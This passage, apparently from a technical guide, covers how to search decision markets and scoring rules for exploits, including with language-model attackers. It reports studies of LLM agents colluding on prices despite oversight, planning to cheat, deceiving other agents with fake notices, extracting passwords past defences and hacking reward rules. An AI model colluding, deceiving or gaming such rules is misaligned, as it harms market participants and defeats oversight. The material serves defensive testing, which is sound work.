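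The number of runs matters because a little noise would reverse the margin between 36.9 and 36.8 and make everyone bidding 50% look like a second equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues tested 100 random versions of a similar auction. They found many such false equilibria with 100 runs per combination, and steadily fewer as they raised the number to 1,000. If every payoff in the table is accurate to within ε, nobody can gain more than 2ε by switching from one of the table's equilibria to another listed strategy. Guaranteeing the supplier specification's $50 tolerance this way requires payoffs accurate to within $25, which takes about 38,000 runs per combination with the payment noise calculated earlier.

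Such guarantees can be very conservative. In another example with only 20 runs per combination, the worst-case bound allowed an error of up to 5.63 in each payoff. Resampling the same data suggested, at the 95% level, that no bidder could gain more than 0.72 by switching. The true maximum gain was 0.01.

Ten interchangeable traders with five strategies can produce 1,001 combinations, and with ten strategies 92,378. Checking a single candidate equilibrium requires far fewer. To find out whether universal honesty is an equilibrium among ten strategies, the tester needs only the all-honest combination and the nine in which one trader switches to another strategy. This check won't reveal any other equilibria.

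Researchers have compared auction rules in this way since the early 2000s. According to Wellman and colleagues, Phelps and others compared two designs for a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both make offers, by modelling how a population of traders would move between strategies. They later used a genetic search to find a strategy that did well against the traders at equilibrium, which is step 5 above. Since 2017, a framework called PSRO has used deep reinforcement learning to generate the loop's new strategies. Slow simulators limit how much of the loop researchers can run. In a supply-chain tournament where one run took seven hours of processor time, correcting for lucky or unlucky demand cut the amount of simulation needed by up to half.

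### Drifting into uninformative agreement

Some forecasts can't be scored against an outcome, such as forecasts about options the decision-maker rejects. Peer prediction instead scores participants by comparing their answers with one another's. Its simplest version, output agreement, gives two people a score of 1 if their answers match and 0 otherwise.

Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, studied what happens as participants learn. In one of their examples, half of all pieces of work are good. A grader recognises bad work 80% of the time and good work 90% of the time. Under output agreement, a grader's expected payments are:

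| Grader's strategy | Partner is honest | Partner always says "bad" | Partner always says "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Always say "bad" | 0.45 | 1 | 0 |
| Always say "good" | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |

Honest grading passes the single-participant test because a grader with an honest partner loses at least 0.20 by switching to another strategy. But if all graders always say "good", each earns 1 without reading anything.

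Replicator dynamics, a model borrowed from evolutionary biology, predicts where a mixed population will end up. Strategies that earn more than average gain users:

growth in a strategy's share = share × (its payoff − average payoff)

If 65% of graders are honest and the rest always say "good", the honest ones earn 0.68 and the others about 0.71, so the share of honest graders falls to zero. Honesty survives only if more than about 69% of graders start out honest.

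Shnayder and colleagues fitted similar models to 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions in 17 online courses. For each question and mechanism, they started from 100 random mixes of strategies and counted how many ended in honesty. They had first examined the mechanisms on small invented examples. (The rule that Jurca and Faltings proposed in 2009 appears only there, because it handles just two grades.)

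| Mechanism | What it rewards | Where populations tend to go |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | Matching a peer | Often a single constant answer |
| Original peer prediction | Reports that predict a peer's report well | Often a single constant answer |
| Jurca and Faltings's rule | Partial agreement among four graders | Close to a constant answer, although that answer isn't itself an equilibrium |
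| Logarithmic truth serum | Answers more common among peers than in the whole population | Honesty with very many peers per task; sometimes a constant answer even with 16 |
| Multi-task agreement | Matching on the same work more often than on different work | Honesty with two grades; with more, sometimes merging grades that graders confuse |
| Correlated agreement | As above, but also pairs of grades that tend to occur together | Honesty most reliably |

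Subtracting agreement on different work removes the reward for constant answers. In the example, honest graders agree on the same work 75% of the time and on different work 50.5% of the time, so they earn the difference, 0.245. Two graders who always say "good" agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing.

The success of correlated agreement depends partly on the assumption that honesty is simpler than dishonest strategies that still require reading the work. In one example, the mechanism pays exactly as much for merging the two lowest grades as for honesty. Shnayder and colleagues broke such ties by subtracting a tiny amount from the payoff of these dishonest strategies. They also treated the grades students gave as what the students really thought.

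Effort is another difficulty. If the effort of reading the work outweighs a reward of 0.245, a grader will do better to answer without reading. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated mechanisms on three million assessments and found the reward for effort fairly low under all of them, because peers often disagreed. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, found that mechanisms' theoretical robustness to strategic reporting was a rather unreliable guide to their performance in simulations. Evidence from human participants is mixed. Shnayder and colleagues cite one experiment in which online workers coordinated on an uninformative answer and another in which they didn't, possibly because there were too many answers to choose from.

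### Collusion among language models

Language models can propose agreements to one another, so a test has to control whether they can talk. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested sellers running on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a continuous double auction. The sellers colluded more when they could message one another. Oversight could reduce collusion, but sellers under urgent pressure could keep coordinating prices despite regulatory scrutiny. Both models are now old, and the auctions were short. The experiment also tested collusion on prices, and forecasters might find the averaging scheme harder to think of than a high price.

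Forecasters who talk to each other may also agree for good reasons. Suppose two agents start from 0.5 and see independent evidence, which moves one to 0.6 and the other to 0.8. If they honestly combine their evidence, both should report about 0.86 (odds of 1.5 × 4 = 6 to 1). If they average their beliefs to get the certain profit, both will report 0.70. In a simulation, the tester can tell the two cases apart because they know what each agent saw.

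But an agent might report 0.70 because it is used to averaging opinions. The tester can rerun the session and pay each agent its own score minus the other's, so that the pair can't profit from averaging. If the agents still report 0.70, profit probably isn't the reason. The tester also needs a run without messages, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and could submit matching reports without any agreement.

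### Starting points, memory and learning rules

When a mechanism has several equilibria, the predicted result can depend on where the participants start. The online-course study drew its 100 random starting mixes as if every mix were equally likely, but real participants might nearly all begin by following the instructions, or by copying a trick they had just read about. A tester should report the decision loss at every equilibrium found, along with the starting mixes that lead to it. Each run also has to include at least a few users of every strategy, because replicator dynamics can't introduce a strategy that nobody uses. A population that starts 100% honest would therefore stay honest under any mechanism.

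*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) uses stability to choose among equilibria. An equilibrium is stable if participants return to it after a small disturbance. If it is unstable, any small error pushes them further away, so a designer can't count on participants to stay honest even if honesty is each one's best response.

The learning algorithm also matters, especially what it can remember. The forecasters who believed 0.3 and 0.7 each gain 0.04 per round by colluding. If one of them secretly reports honestly and still collects the agreed side payments, she expects to gain 0.08 in that round, so in a single round the agreement depends on trust. If they meet repeatedly, and a cheated partner remembers and never colludes again, the cheater gains an extra 0.04 once but loses 0.04 in every later round. Keeping the agreement is then at least as profitable as cheating if the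 chance of another round is at least one half.

Learners that see only the current round can't discover this threat, and would make the mechanism look safer than it is. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) analyses a family of learning algorithms, including replicator dynamics, rather than relying on a single one. A tester can approximate this in simulation by repeating the runs with several algorithms, including some that remember earlier rounds. If the population stays honest under one algorithm and colludes under another, the tester should count the collusion as an exploit, since real participants may learn either way.

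## Searching for many different exploits instead of one

Fixing one exploit can make another worse. In the supplier specification, raising b to about $3,020 stops two of B's agents from profiting by lying. But the market's payments grow in proportion to b, so the same change could raise the guaranteed profit of two colluding forecasters, whose probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, from $174 to about $527. A designer who knows about both exploits can look for a change that stops both.

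A search for the highest payoff is bad at producing a list of different exploits. It ranks strategies by payoff alone, so it drops a rounding trick worth $100 as soon as it finds a lie worth $335. Running it from more starting points mostly leads back to the same lie. The tester can repair the mechanism and search again, but then she has to choose each repair before she knows which other exploits it must handle. Open-ended searches keep less profitable strategies too, if they differ enough from the rest.

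### Rewarding difference

Novelty search ignores payoff and scores each new strategy by its distance from its nearest neighbours in an archive of strategies already tried. In the two-option example, suppose the archive contains only the honest report, 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B. Reporting A at 0.3 scores higher than reporting A at 0.5 because it is further from the honest report, even though it loses more money (0.34 instead of 0.08). Lowering the report for A further soon takes it below B, where the exploit becomes profitable.

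Mouret and Clune (2015) note in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that novelty search can beat payoff-driven search when the route to a good solution passes through bad ones. But it works poorly when the range of possible behaviours is very large. For example, a trader can lose money in endless different ways, and novelty search will keep collecting them.

### MAP-Elites in a decision market

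Quality-diversity algorithms look for strategies that are both different and good. Mouret and Clune's version, MAP-Elites, divides strategies into cells by their characteristics and keeps the best one in each cell. For the supplier market, it would work as follows:

1. Describe an attack as a list of moves, giving the account, time and forecasts for each trade, along with any moves outside the market.
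2. Choose a measure of performance, here the deviation gain, and two or more characteristics to serve as axes. Divide the axes into cells.
3. Generate some random attacks and simulate them. Put each one in the cell that matches its characteristics, keeping only the most profitable attack per cell.
4. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its attack and randomly change the copy.
5. Simulate the copy and find its cell. Store it if the cell is empty or if it earns more than the attack already there.
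6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the computing budget runs out.

Suppose the axes are the number of accounts and the share of the deviation gain that comes from outside the market. This share can exceed 100%. The agent who reports both suppliers near 0.45 gains $400 outside the market and loses $265 in it, so her outside income is 296% of her $135 gain. A filled cell would tell the designer:

| Accounts | Outside share up to 50% | 50% to 100% | Over 100% |
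|---|---|---|---|
| One | The market itself rewards a false forecast; check the decision rule | The market and an outside stake reward the same lie; raising b makes it worse | The attacker pays to steer the decision; raise b or exclude people with a stake |
| Several | Splitting trades or taking extra turns pays; check rounding and turn limits | Extra accounts bring in market profit and also steer the decision; fix identity checks before changing b | The attacker gets round a limit on one person's influence; fix identity checks |

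If the buyer always chose the leading supplier, the last trader's lie would earn $335 and go in the top left cell. If the trader also received an outside payment of $500 when B wins, the same lie would earn $835, with 60% coming from outside the market, and go in the top middle cell. Under the randomized rule, a single false trade is no longer profitable in the market, so an attack in either of those cells would have to use repeated trading or exploit a bug.

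These axes make the results easy to read but may not help the search. An attack that loses money has no outside share, and if all such attacks go into one extra column, the honest report will replace the unprofitable lies that lead to the exploit. A third axis that divides the forecast reported for A into bands of 0.1 would preserve the best lie in each band. Random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 put B ahead of A about one time in four when they start from a stored report of 0.3 for A and 0.2 for B, compared with one time in 5,000 when they start from the honest report.

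### Archives against plain optimizers

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) compared several searches in which a language model writes strategies as computer programs. A hill-climbing search kept one program per side and tried to improve it. A novelty search kept every program that was new. A quality-diversity search also kept new programs, but replaced an existing program when a similar one performed better. A control asked the model for new programs without reporting how the old ones had performed.

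In a game of pursuit, each search produced 250 programs per side. The quality-diversity search had the best combined score for quality and variety. But when the best programs from the different searches played one another, the differences weren't statistically significant. Even the control version produced good pursuers. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the language model already contained a lot of knowledge about such problems.

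In the other game, programs tried to get a password out of a language model protected by one of seven defences. Each search wrote 300 attacks and reliably beat the first two defences. The table gives median success rates over four runs against the other five.

| Search | Defence 3 | Defence 4 | Defence 5 | Defence 6 | Defence 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
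| Novelty | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Hill-climbing | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| No feedback | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The advantage over hill-climbing is modest, and there were only four runs. The seventh defence combined the previous four. The archives contained attacks that beat each of those four individually, but no single attack that beat them all. Similarly, a search for exploits in a decision market could store two tricks separately and miss an exploit that needs both.

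*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used MAP-Elites in Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell, so that all programs competed for the same place, the search did worse, especially in later rounds. They also ran 294 searches of 1,000 steps, each against a different human-written program. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but the average program beat or tied with only 27.9%. Exploits found against one set of simulated traders may be just as specialised, so the tester should try each one against other sets.

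Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* that evolutionary prompting rediscovered 53% of known loopholes in simulated institutional rules, while reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% on the same budget. The evidence that archives find a variety of attacks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they find the single best one. A tester who only wants to know whether any gain exceeds $50 should start with the plain searches described earlier.

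### Tax schemes against audit rules

In co-evolution, the opposition adapts too. In *Detecting tax evasion*, Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016) applied co-evolution to American partnership tax because they wanted to anticipate how tax evaders would respond to changes in auditing.

The test case was a known tax scheme called iBOB. In the example, Mr Jones's share of a hotel is worth $198 and has a tax basis, roughly its cost for tax purposes, of $119. If the partnership that owns the hotel sells it, he has a taxable gain of $79. Before the sale, a family trust that he controls buys the stake in that partnership with a $198 promissory note that it never intends to honour. The trust can then use a tax election to raise the basis to $198, which eliminates the taxable gain.

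The program evolved a population of 100 transaction sequences alongside 100 audit score sheets. Each sheet divided a total weight of 1 among several suspicious features, because auditors have limited resources. A scheme's audit score was the sum of the weights of the features it showed, and the evader's score was

deductible loss × (1 − audit score)

The auditor's score was the negative of the evader's. For a scheme with an $80 loss and an audit score of 0.25, the evader would score 60 and the auditor −60. The program tested each scheme against half the sheets and each sheet against half the schemes, then bred from the better ones for 100 generations. Hemberg and colleagues ran the program 100 times for each version of the audit sheets.

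| What the audit sheets could detect | Result |
|---|---|
| Three suspicious features, but not iBOB | iBOB emerged in 34% of runs |
| iBOB and the three other features | No scheme did well |
| The same four, but one always had zero weight | Schemes and audit sheets kept overtaking each other |

In the first version, the evaders began with more obvious schemes, and iBOB became dominant only after the audit sheets had evolved to catch those. The audit sheets' adaptation pushed the search away from the first exploit it found. In the third version, new schemes spread quickly, and the audit sheets took longer to evolve to catch them.

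A tester who ran the first version once would miss iBOB about two times in three, but ten independent runs would have a 98% chance of finding it at least once. Hemberg and colleagues also knew the scheme in advance and supplied all its components. They limited the program to five parties and a short list of assets, and acknowledge that they did so because the search needed help.

### Evolving the market rules

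For the supplier market, one population could consist of attacks and the other of rule settings, such as the minimum probability for each supplier, the limit on trades per account and b. Each setting needs to be scored on how well it supports good decisions under honest trading as well as on how well it resists attacks. Otherwise, a setting that stops everyone from trading could score best. Dharna and colleagues faced the same problem when they evolved defences for the password game, so they rejected any defence that failed to answer harmless questions.

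Rules and attacks can also develop in cycles, with each new rule stopping the latest attack but failing against an older one. In Core War, Kumar and colleagues counted 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles when new programs had to compete against as many as ten previous winners instead of only the latest. The tester should likewise keep old attacks and rerun them against every new rule.

Old attacks alone aren't enough. *CoDeL* (2026) trains AI agents to resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. When the set of attacks was fixed, their success rate fell from 40% to under 5% in three rounds, and the defender learned little in the later rounds. When the attacker and defender both adapted, the rate fell more slowly, from 29% to 3% over ten rounds. When only the attacker adapted, its success rate rose from 27% to 66%.

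Co-evolution can stall if one side becomes too strong. If the audit sheets catch everything, all schemes score equally badly and the search can't use the scores to choose among them. Co-evolution may also find fewer kinds of attack. In *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*, Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) found better solutions by evolving both sides than by evolving one, but the solutions covered a narrower range. A tester who wants a broad list of exploits should first run an archive search against fixed rules.

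### Variants, blind spots and missing moves

An archive can look more varied than it is. The $135 lie earns the same amount from one account or several, so it can fill a cell in both rows of the grid and be counted as two exploits.

The choice of axes can also hide exploits. A grid based on accounts and outside income puts an attack that withholds news until the close in the same cell as one that opens with a false forecast, and keeps only the more profitable one. Some newer methods don't need the designer to choose axes. Dharna and colleagues used a language model to judge whether a program was new, while Anne and colleagues compared videos of the strategies being played. But two programs can look different and make the same trades. *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites* (Norstein, Ellefsen and Glette, 2023) found that hand-made axes sped up exploration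 in simulations of virtual creatures, though the search also worked without them. A practical compromise is to repeat the search with different hand-made axes, such as the time of the first trade and the size of the decision loss.

*DEI* (2026) argues that every language model is biased towards certain kinds of programs, so a search that uses only one model to write attacks will explore less widely than its number of attempts suggests.

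A cell may be empty because no such attack exists, because the search failed to find one, or because the simulator lacks a necessary move. If the simulator has no outside payments, every cell with an outside share above zero will stay empty. Letting a language model write code doesn't remove this limit. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the search could rewrite only certain functions within a fixed program.

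### Separating exploits from bugs

A search will exploit a programming error as readily as a bad incentive, and an archive can store the same error in many cells. The tester should take every profitable entry through these steps:

1. **Replay the attack.** Use the same random draws and check every payment by hand. If the sponsor pays out $100 and the traders receive $200, the simulator has a bug.
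2. **Measure the gain again on fresh draws.** Each cell tends to keep the attack with the luckiest result. *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026) used a 3 × 3 MAP-Elites grid to find better ways of carrying out large trades. The gains didn't carry over to new data, where performance across the cells was 2.4% worse on average.
3. **Add any missing costs.** These may include fees, deposits and the cost of opening accounts. According to *GoAnt* (2026), earlier automated searches for trading signals left the cost of executing trades out of their objectives.
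4. **Strip the attack down.** Remove one move at a time and keep only those that the profit depends on. Attacks that reduce to the same moves are duplicates.
5. **Run it on a test copy of the live software.** If it works only in the simulator, it is a simulator bug. If it works in the live software but breaks the written rules, it is still a real exploit, and the programmers need to fix the code.
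6. **Check that a real participant could do it.** She must have the money, the information and the opportunity at the right moment. An attack that depends on reading another trader's private signal fails this check unless signals can leak.
7. **Explain who loses the money and why.** If nobody can, the tester should list the attack as unresolved instead of discarding it.

After fixing a simulator bug, the tester has to run the search again. A false exploit that seemed to earn $5,000 because of the bug would have replaced a real $135 exploit in the same cell, and deleting the false entry doesn't restore the real one.

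## Using language models as attackers

A language model can take the written rules as input and propose new moves, while a search algorithm can only combine moves that somebody has already coded.

For example, suppose the supplier contract counts a delivery as on time if the carrier's tracking page shows "delivered" by the due date. A language model might generate a plan in which supplier B's agent raises the forecast for B and, if the goods are late, sends an empty box. Suppose also that the honest traders have settled on 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B. Under the randomized rule with b = $1,000, raising B to 0.95 would earn the agent an expected $1,558, less postage, because the record is certain to show success. The chance that the buyer actually gets the goods on time would fall from 0.65 to 0.25. The supplier specification excluded false delivery records from the test, so none of the searches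 described so far could have found this exploit.

### From a written plan to a tested exploit

A plan in words is only a hypothesis until somebody shows that it pays. The tester can turn one into the other as follows:

1. **Propose.** Give the model the rules, the payment formula and one participant's position, and ask for the plan with the highest payoff.
2. **Translate.** Convert the plan into moves the simulator can run, such as "report 0.95 for B" and "record a late delivery as on time". If the simulator lacks a move, add it or list the plan as untested.
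3. **Score.** Run the plan and calculate the deviation gain and the decision loss.
4. **Check.** Ask an expert whether a real participant could do this. For the empty box, she would want to know who can see the tracking page and what happens to a supplier who gets caught.
5. **Patch.** Change the rules to stop the exploit, give the model the new version and start again.

### Rediscovering old loopholes

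SocioHack, the collection of simulated rule systems behind the 53% and 61% figures in the previous section, tests most of this pipeline. Liu and colleagues built 72 rule systems in three sets:

- **Historical (32).** These are real regulations, including rules on insider trading, airline tickets and drug patents. The researchers removed the amendments that later closed known loopholes.
- **Synthetic (20).** OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote these rules around planted loopholes, and people checked them.
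- **Fictional (20).** These are the synthetic rules moved to invented worlds, such as a magical academy, with the same loopholes and point values.

The attacker was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. In each of ten rounds it received the rules, the scoring criteria and the patches so far, and wrote six plans. It was told to aim for a high score, and its instructions didn't mention loopholes. It wasn't given the list of actions the simulator could carry out, or their effects. Google's Gemini-3-flash was the simulator. It matched each plan to actions on that list, estimated the results and added up the points. A plan that violated a patch earned nothing. Other plans earned more if they ranked high among the six and beat the best score so far. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the attacker to make rewarded plans more likely, and each successful exploit led to a new patch.

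Known-exploit recall is the share of removed or planted patches whose loophole at least one plan exploited. Precision is the share of the attacker's exploits that matched one of those patches. Each method could write up to 60 plans per rule system.

| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
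| Best-of-N: 60 plans from the untrained model, no feedback | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary prompting: combining and changing earlier plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Repeated prompting with the patches, no training | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the historical rules but not on either planted set. Best-of-N sampling scored 7.5 points lower than reinforcement learning on the historical rules and 8.5 points higher on the fictional ones. A tester who lacks the resources to train a model can therefore start by asking an untrained one for 60 plans. On two of the three sets, showing the untrained model its own patches worked worse than giving it no feedback.

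Liu and colleagues multiplied all the penalties in the historical scoring criteria by factors from 0 to 20. Higher penalties delayed the first successful exploit, but the attacker still eventually found most of the loopholes. This makes sense if the exploits don't trigger the penalties. Similarly, a larger fine for "manipulative trading" would not stop an exploit that doesn't meet the definition.

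Liu and colleagues also asked the model whether its own exploits were exploitative, and it flagged only 37% of them. It flagged those with obvious legal or ethical problems more reliably than those that relied on unclear procedures or on how institutions interact.

When the researchers extended the search from 10 rounds to 100 in five rule systems, new loopholes kept accumulating, partly because many patches banned a visible feature of an exploit and left the underlying incentive in place. The same could happen in the two-option example, where the last trader reports 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B. A ban on forecasts below 0.15 would stop that report, but she could report 0.16 for A and still earn 0.335. Randomizing the decision removes her reason to lie about A.

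### How far to trust the 61%

Liu and colleagues found the historical loopholes in news reports, forums and policy documents, so the attacker's training data may have described them. Sampling alone, without further training, recovered more than half of them, as one would expect if the model had already learned many of the tricks. In the drug patent rules, the attacker's patches followed the order of the real reforms, from a 2003 statute to a 2013 court ruling, and then went on to measures that Congress has debated but not passed. Liu and colleagues cite those last patches as an example of novelty, but a model trained on text about the debate could have produced the same sequence.

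The attacker recovered about 52% of the planted patches in both realistic and invented settings. Remembering particular regulations therefore can't be the whole explanation, since an attacker that could do only that should have failed on rules that had never existed. But the planted loopholes came from ten familiar types, such as staying just below a threshold or improving a statistic instead of the thing it measures. The results are good evidence that a model can apply known tricks to unfamiliar rules, but much weaker evidence that it can invent a new kind of trick.

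The figures are also unstable. Best-of-N recall was 44% on the synthetic rules and 61% on the fictional ones, even though the two sets contain the same loopholes. Changing the story moved recall by 16 points, about twice reinforcement learning's lead on the historical rules.

Gemini also judged which plans matched which patches. On a balanced sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with the human verdict 93 times, while the two people who first labelled each pair agreed with each other only 83% of the time. But a patch counts as found if the judge matches it to any one of the plans, so rare mistakes can add up. If the judge wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, and its mistakes were independent, a missed patch compared with 30 plans would have a 26% chance of being counted as found.

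The judge may also give too much credit to broad plans. It gave one airline plan credit for nine of the ten amendments. The plan advised the traveller to look for "hidden city" tickets (booking a longer trip and getting off at the connection), bring only hand luggage, compare fuel surcharges and keep frequent flyer accounts off unusual bookings. It is hard to find nine separate working exploits in this plan, which has one clear exploit and some supporting advice.

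The simulator is another source of error. Human annotators accepted its interpretation of a plan in 115 of 128 judgements. To test whether the attacker had learned to exploit quirks of the simulator rather than the rules, Liu and colleagues showed the attacking model 441 pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance. This is only mildly reassuring, because training can push a model towards high-scoring plans without teaching it to predict scores when asked. Gemini wrote the patches, simulated the results and judged the matches, so a consistent misreading could have affected all three stages.

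The hidden action list sets a further limit. The attacker could write anything, but the simulator gave credit only for actions on its list, so training rewarded only moves that the designers had already thought of. In such a simulator, the empty box would earn no credit unless somebody had listed false delivery records as an action.

### Which parts carry over to forecasting

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have used language models to search for exploits in a decision market or scoring rule. SocioHack suggests that language models could help find weaknesses in the wording, such as vague proposals, badly defined outcomes and gaps in the settlement rules. It provides much less evidence about whether they could find exploits that depend on exact forecasts, the timing of trades and the reactions of others.

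Forecast-based mechanisms are easier to test with attackers than most regulations are, because their payments come from a formula and the tester can measure an attacker's profit without asking another model. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) measured attackers' profits in four simple economic games. A program repeatedly rewrote the instructions of an attacker running on GPT-5.2 and kept the versions that earned the most. In one game, two agents had to agree on how to split 100 units. Each had costs of 30, so there were 40 units of profit to share, and either agent could refuse and end up with nothing. Rewriting the instructions raised the attacker's average profit from 20–22 units to 39–65, depending on which of six models it faced. Against five of them it averaged more than 40, so those models were accepting deals that lost them money.

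The attacker devised its own deceptions, such as a fake official notice in an auction that bids above 3 would count as 0. Wang and colleagues then had the target models turn records of their worst losses into short lists of warnings. With these warnings in their instructions, all six models made a profit against the same attacker in the splitting game.

These attacks exploited gullible agents, and a fake notice could work in almost any auction where bidders can send messages. The tester can check whether a market's rules are also at fault by replaying an attack with messages switched off. The rules are a problem if the attack is still profitable. Even if it isn't, the attack matters wherever AI traders will be able to message one another.

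The closest study of a scoring-rule market is by Begin and colleagues, who told some traders to bet against the truth. With two honest traders and eight malicious ones, the market still picked the right one of two answers 59% of the time. When the researchers made the malicious traders skip bets against a strong consensus, accuracy reached 77%. Both figures are weak evidence about security because the traders sized their bets by a fixed formula and didn't search for better attacks, and no decision depended on the price. Someone with $500 at stake in the decision might well bet against the consensus anyway.

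Prompted models may also be bad at timing. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave language models private clues and had them trade in groups of three under a market scoring rule. Some were told to maximize their earnings over their remaining trades, but their markets were no more or less accurate than the others. The traders' messages suggested that they couldn't plan ahead. They revealed more of their private information in rounds 3, 6 and 9 even when the market lasted nine rounds, as if it were about to end each time. They didn't reveal more at their own final trade, when doing so could no longer reduce their earnings. An attacker that loses track of when the market ends could easily miss the two-option exploit, which pays only the last trader.

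Many of the models in that experiment are now old. Galanis later tested three of the strongest models available in April 2026, and they did better in the three easier kinds of market. In the hardest kind, where traders had to reason through several layers of what the others knew, final prices were still uninformative, often near 0.5.

A model may not learn a strategy that it rarely tries during training. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained small language models to set prices against a rival that kept undercutting them. A price war, though costly, would have deterred the rival and paid off, but no model learned to start one because the models rarely tried it. When the researchers forced price wars into the training, the models learned to start them, but in three out of four runs they did so mostly in situations similar to those where price wars had been forced.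 A tester who trains an attacker should likewise make it try some moves that look unprofitable, such as an absurdly low forecast for A.

### When a language model decides the payment

Some mechanisms pay people for written advice and use a language model to evaluate it, which gives an adviser a reason to write for the evaluator. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) measures this problem by ε, the adviser's influence over the verdict that determines her own pay. For a yes-or-no verdict, ε is how much her wording can change the probability of "yes" when the decision and the other evidence stay the same. If her payment can vary by L, this influence can reduce her reward for being honest rather than lying by up to 2Lε.

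With L = $1,000, keeping that loss within $50 requires ε to be at most 0.025. A language model can propose wordings that might sway the evaluator, and the tester can compare the verdicts each wording receives. Measuring a shift of 0.025 takes about 3,100 verdicts on each of two wordings, and the tester could never compare every possible wording. Della Penna argues that outside testing can't certify a small ε when there are many possible verdicts, and that the guarantee has to come from the design. One option is to evaluate each adviser against evidence that her own report can't affect, such as hidden tests or a later audit.

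### Running a language-model red team

The tester should measure known-exploit recall before attacking the real mechanism. Besides the false forecasts, late trades and rounding errors suggested earlier for the supplier market, the planted exploits could include vague delivery terms and false records. If the model finds 12 of 20 planted exploits, its recall is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. The tester should also report recall for each type of exploit, since an average can hide a type that the model usually misses. In the 100-round SocioHack runs, recall was 80% for credit card rules and 30% for basketball salary rules. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), language-model sellers that had no instructions to cheat all planned to cheat just before leaving the market, but only 16% planned to exploit delays in updating reputations.

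Famous exploits are poor choices for planting because the attacking model may have memorized them. It is better to write new ones and change the names and the setting. If a model wrote the planted exploits, the attacker should come from a different model family, because models with similar training may produce similar exploits.

Using attackers from several model families can also raise recall, since copies of one model tend to share mistakes. Suppose one model finds 12 of 20 plants and another finds 11. Together they might find all 20 or only 12, depending on how much their finds overlap. The tester should therefore choose the second model for its ability to find what the first one missed, even if its own recall is lower. The simulated traders should vary too. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in how model families traded,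 and the models' markets approached the competitive price more slowly than human markets or not at all.

It is worth trying several versions of the attack prompt, and a more elaborate one isn't always better. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes six successive prompts for saboteurs in a simulated marketplace. The third told them to reduce honest agents' earnings and to base their lies on real transactions, and it did 6.7% damage. The next two added more sophisticated targeting and did only 2.4%. Testers should ask the model for the highest payoff, as in SocioHack, where attackers almost never refused. Models often refused when told to "hack this system". If a model refuses, the tester should treat the test as not having taken place.

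The attacker should submit each proposed exploit as a list of trades and other moves, or as a program that makes them, so that the exploit can be run. If an exploit needs a move that the simulator lacks, adding the move is slow, but it is the only way to test the exploit.

To compare two designs, the tester should run the same attackers against both and change only one rule at a time. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) did this with seven populations of language-model agents. Changing only the rule on consequences shifted the average elimination rate of agents by 22 to 58 percentage points, and no rule was safest for every population. A supplier market that withstands attackers built on one model may therefore need retesting when traders switch to another model.

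Attackers that can run code or use the internet also need to be contained. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, recommend insulating markets of AI agents from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and requiring human approval before any output affects the outside world. A red team can use test money, copied accounts and a fake carrier website, so that an attacker can try falsifying a delivery record without harming anyone.

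## Paying outsiders to find exploits

An operator who has run out of ideas for attacks can offer a bounty, a reward for anyone who reports an exploit. Software companies have long paid bounties for security flaws, which typically let someone make a program do what its designers tried to prevent. A hidden incentive, however, can cause harm even when the program works as designed. In the two-option example, the rules allow the last trader to report 0.1 for A, and the market pays her according to the formula.

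### When the exploit breaks no rule

Polymarket (2026) offers up to $5m through Cantina, a bounty platform, for finding flaws in its website and its smart contracts, the blockchain programs that hold traders' money. Traders can manipulate a Bitcoin contract without any such flaw, by trading Bitcoin just before the contract settles. According to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026), researchers estimate that this manipulation moved about $1.28m from ordinary traders to the manipulators. Someone who reported it would probably have earned nothing under the bounty's current terms.

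Kalshi's *Market Bug Bounty Program* comes closer to a bounty for bad incentives. It pays from $25 to over $1,000 for defects in a market's rules, such as a contract on who wins the most seats that doesn't provide for a tie. But the listed defects are all errors, contradictions and gaps, so a clear and consistent rule that rewards lying doesn't fit any of them.

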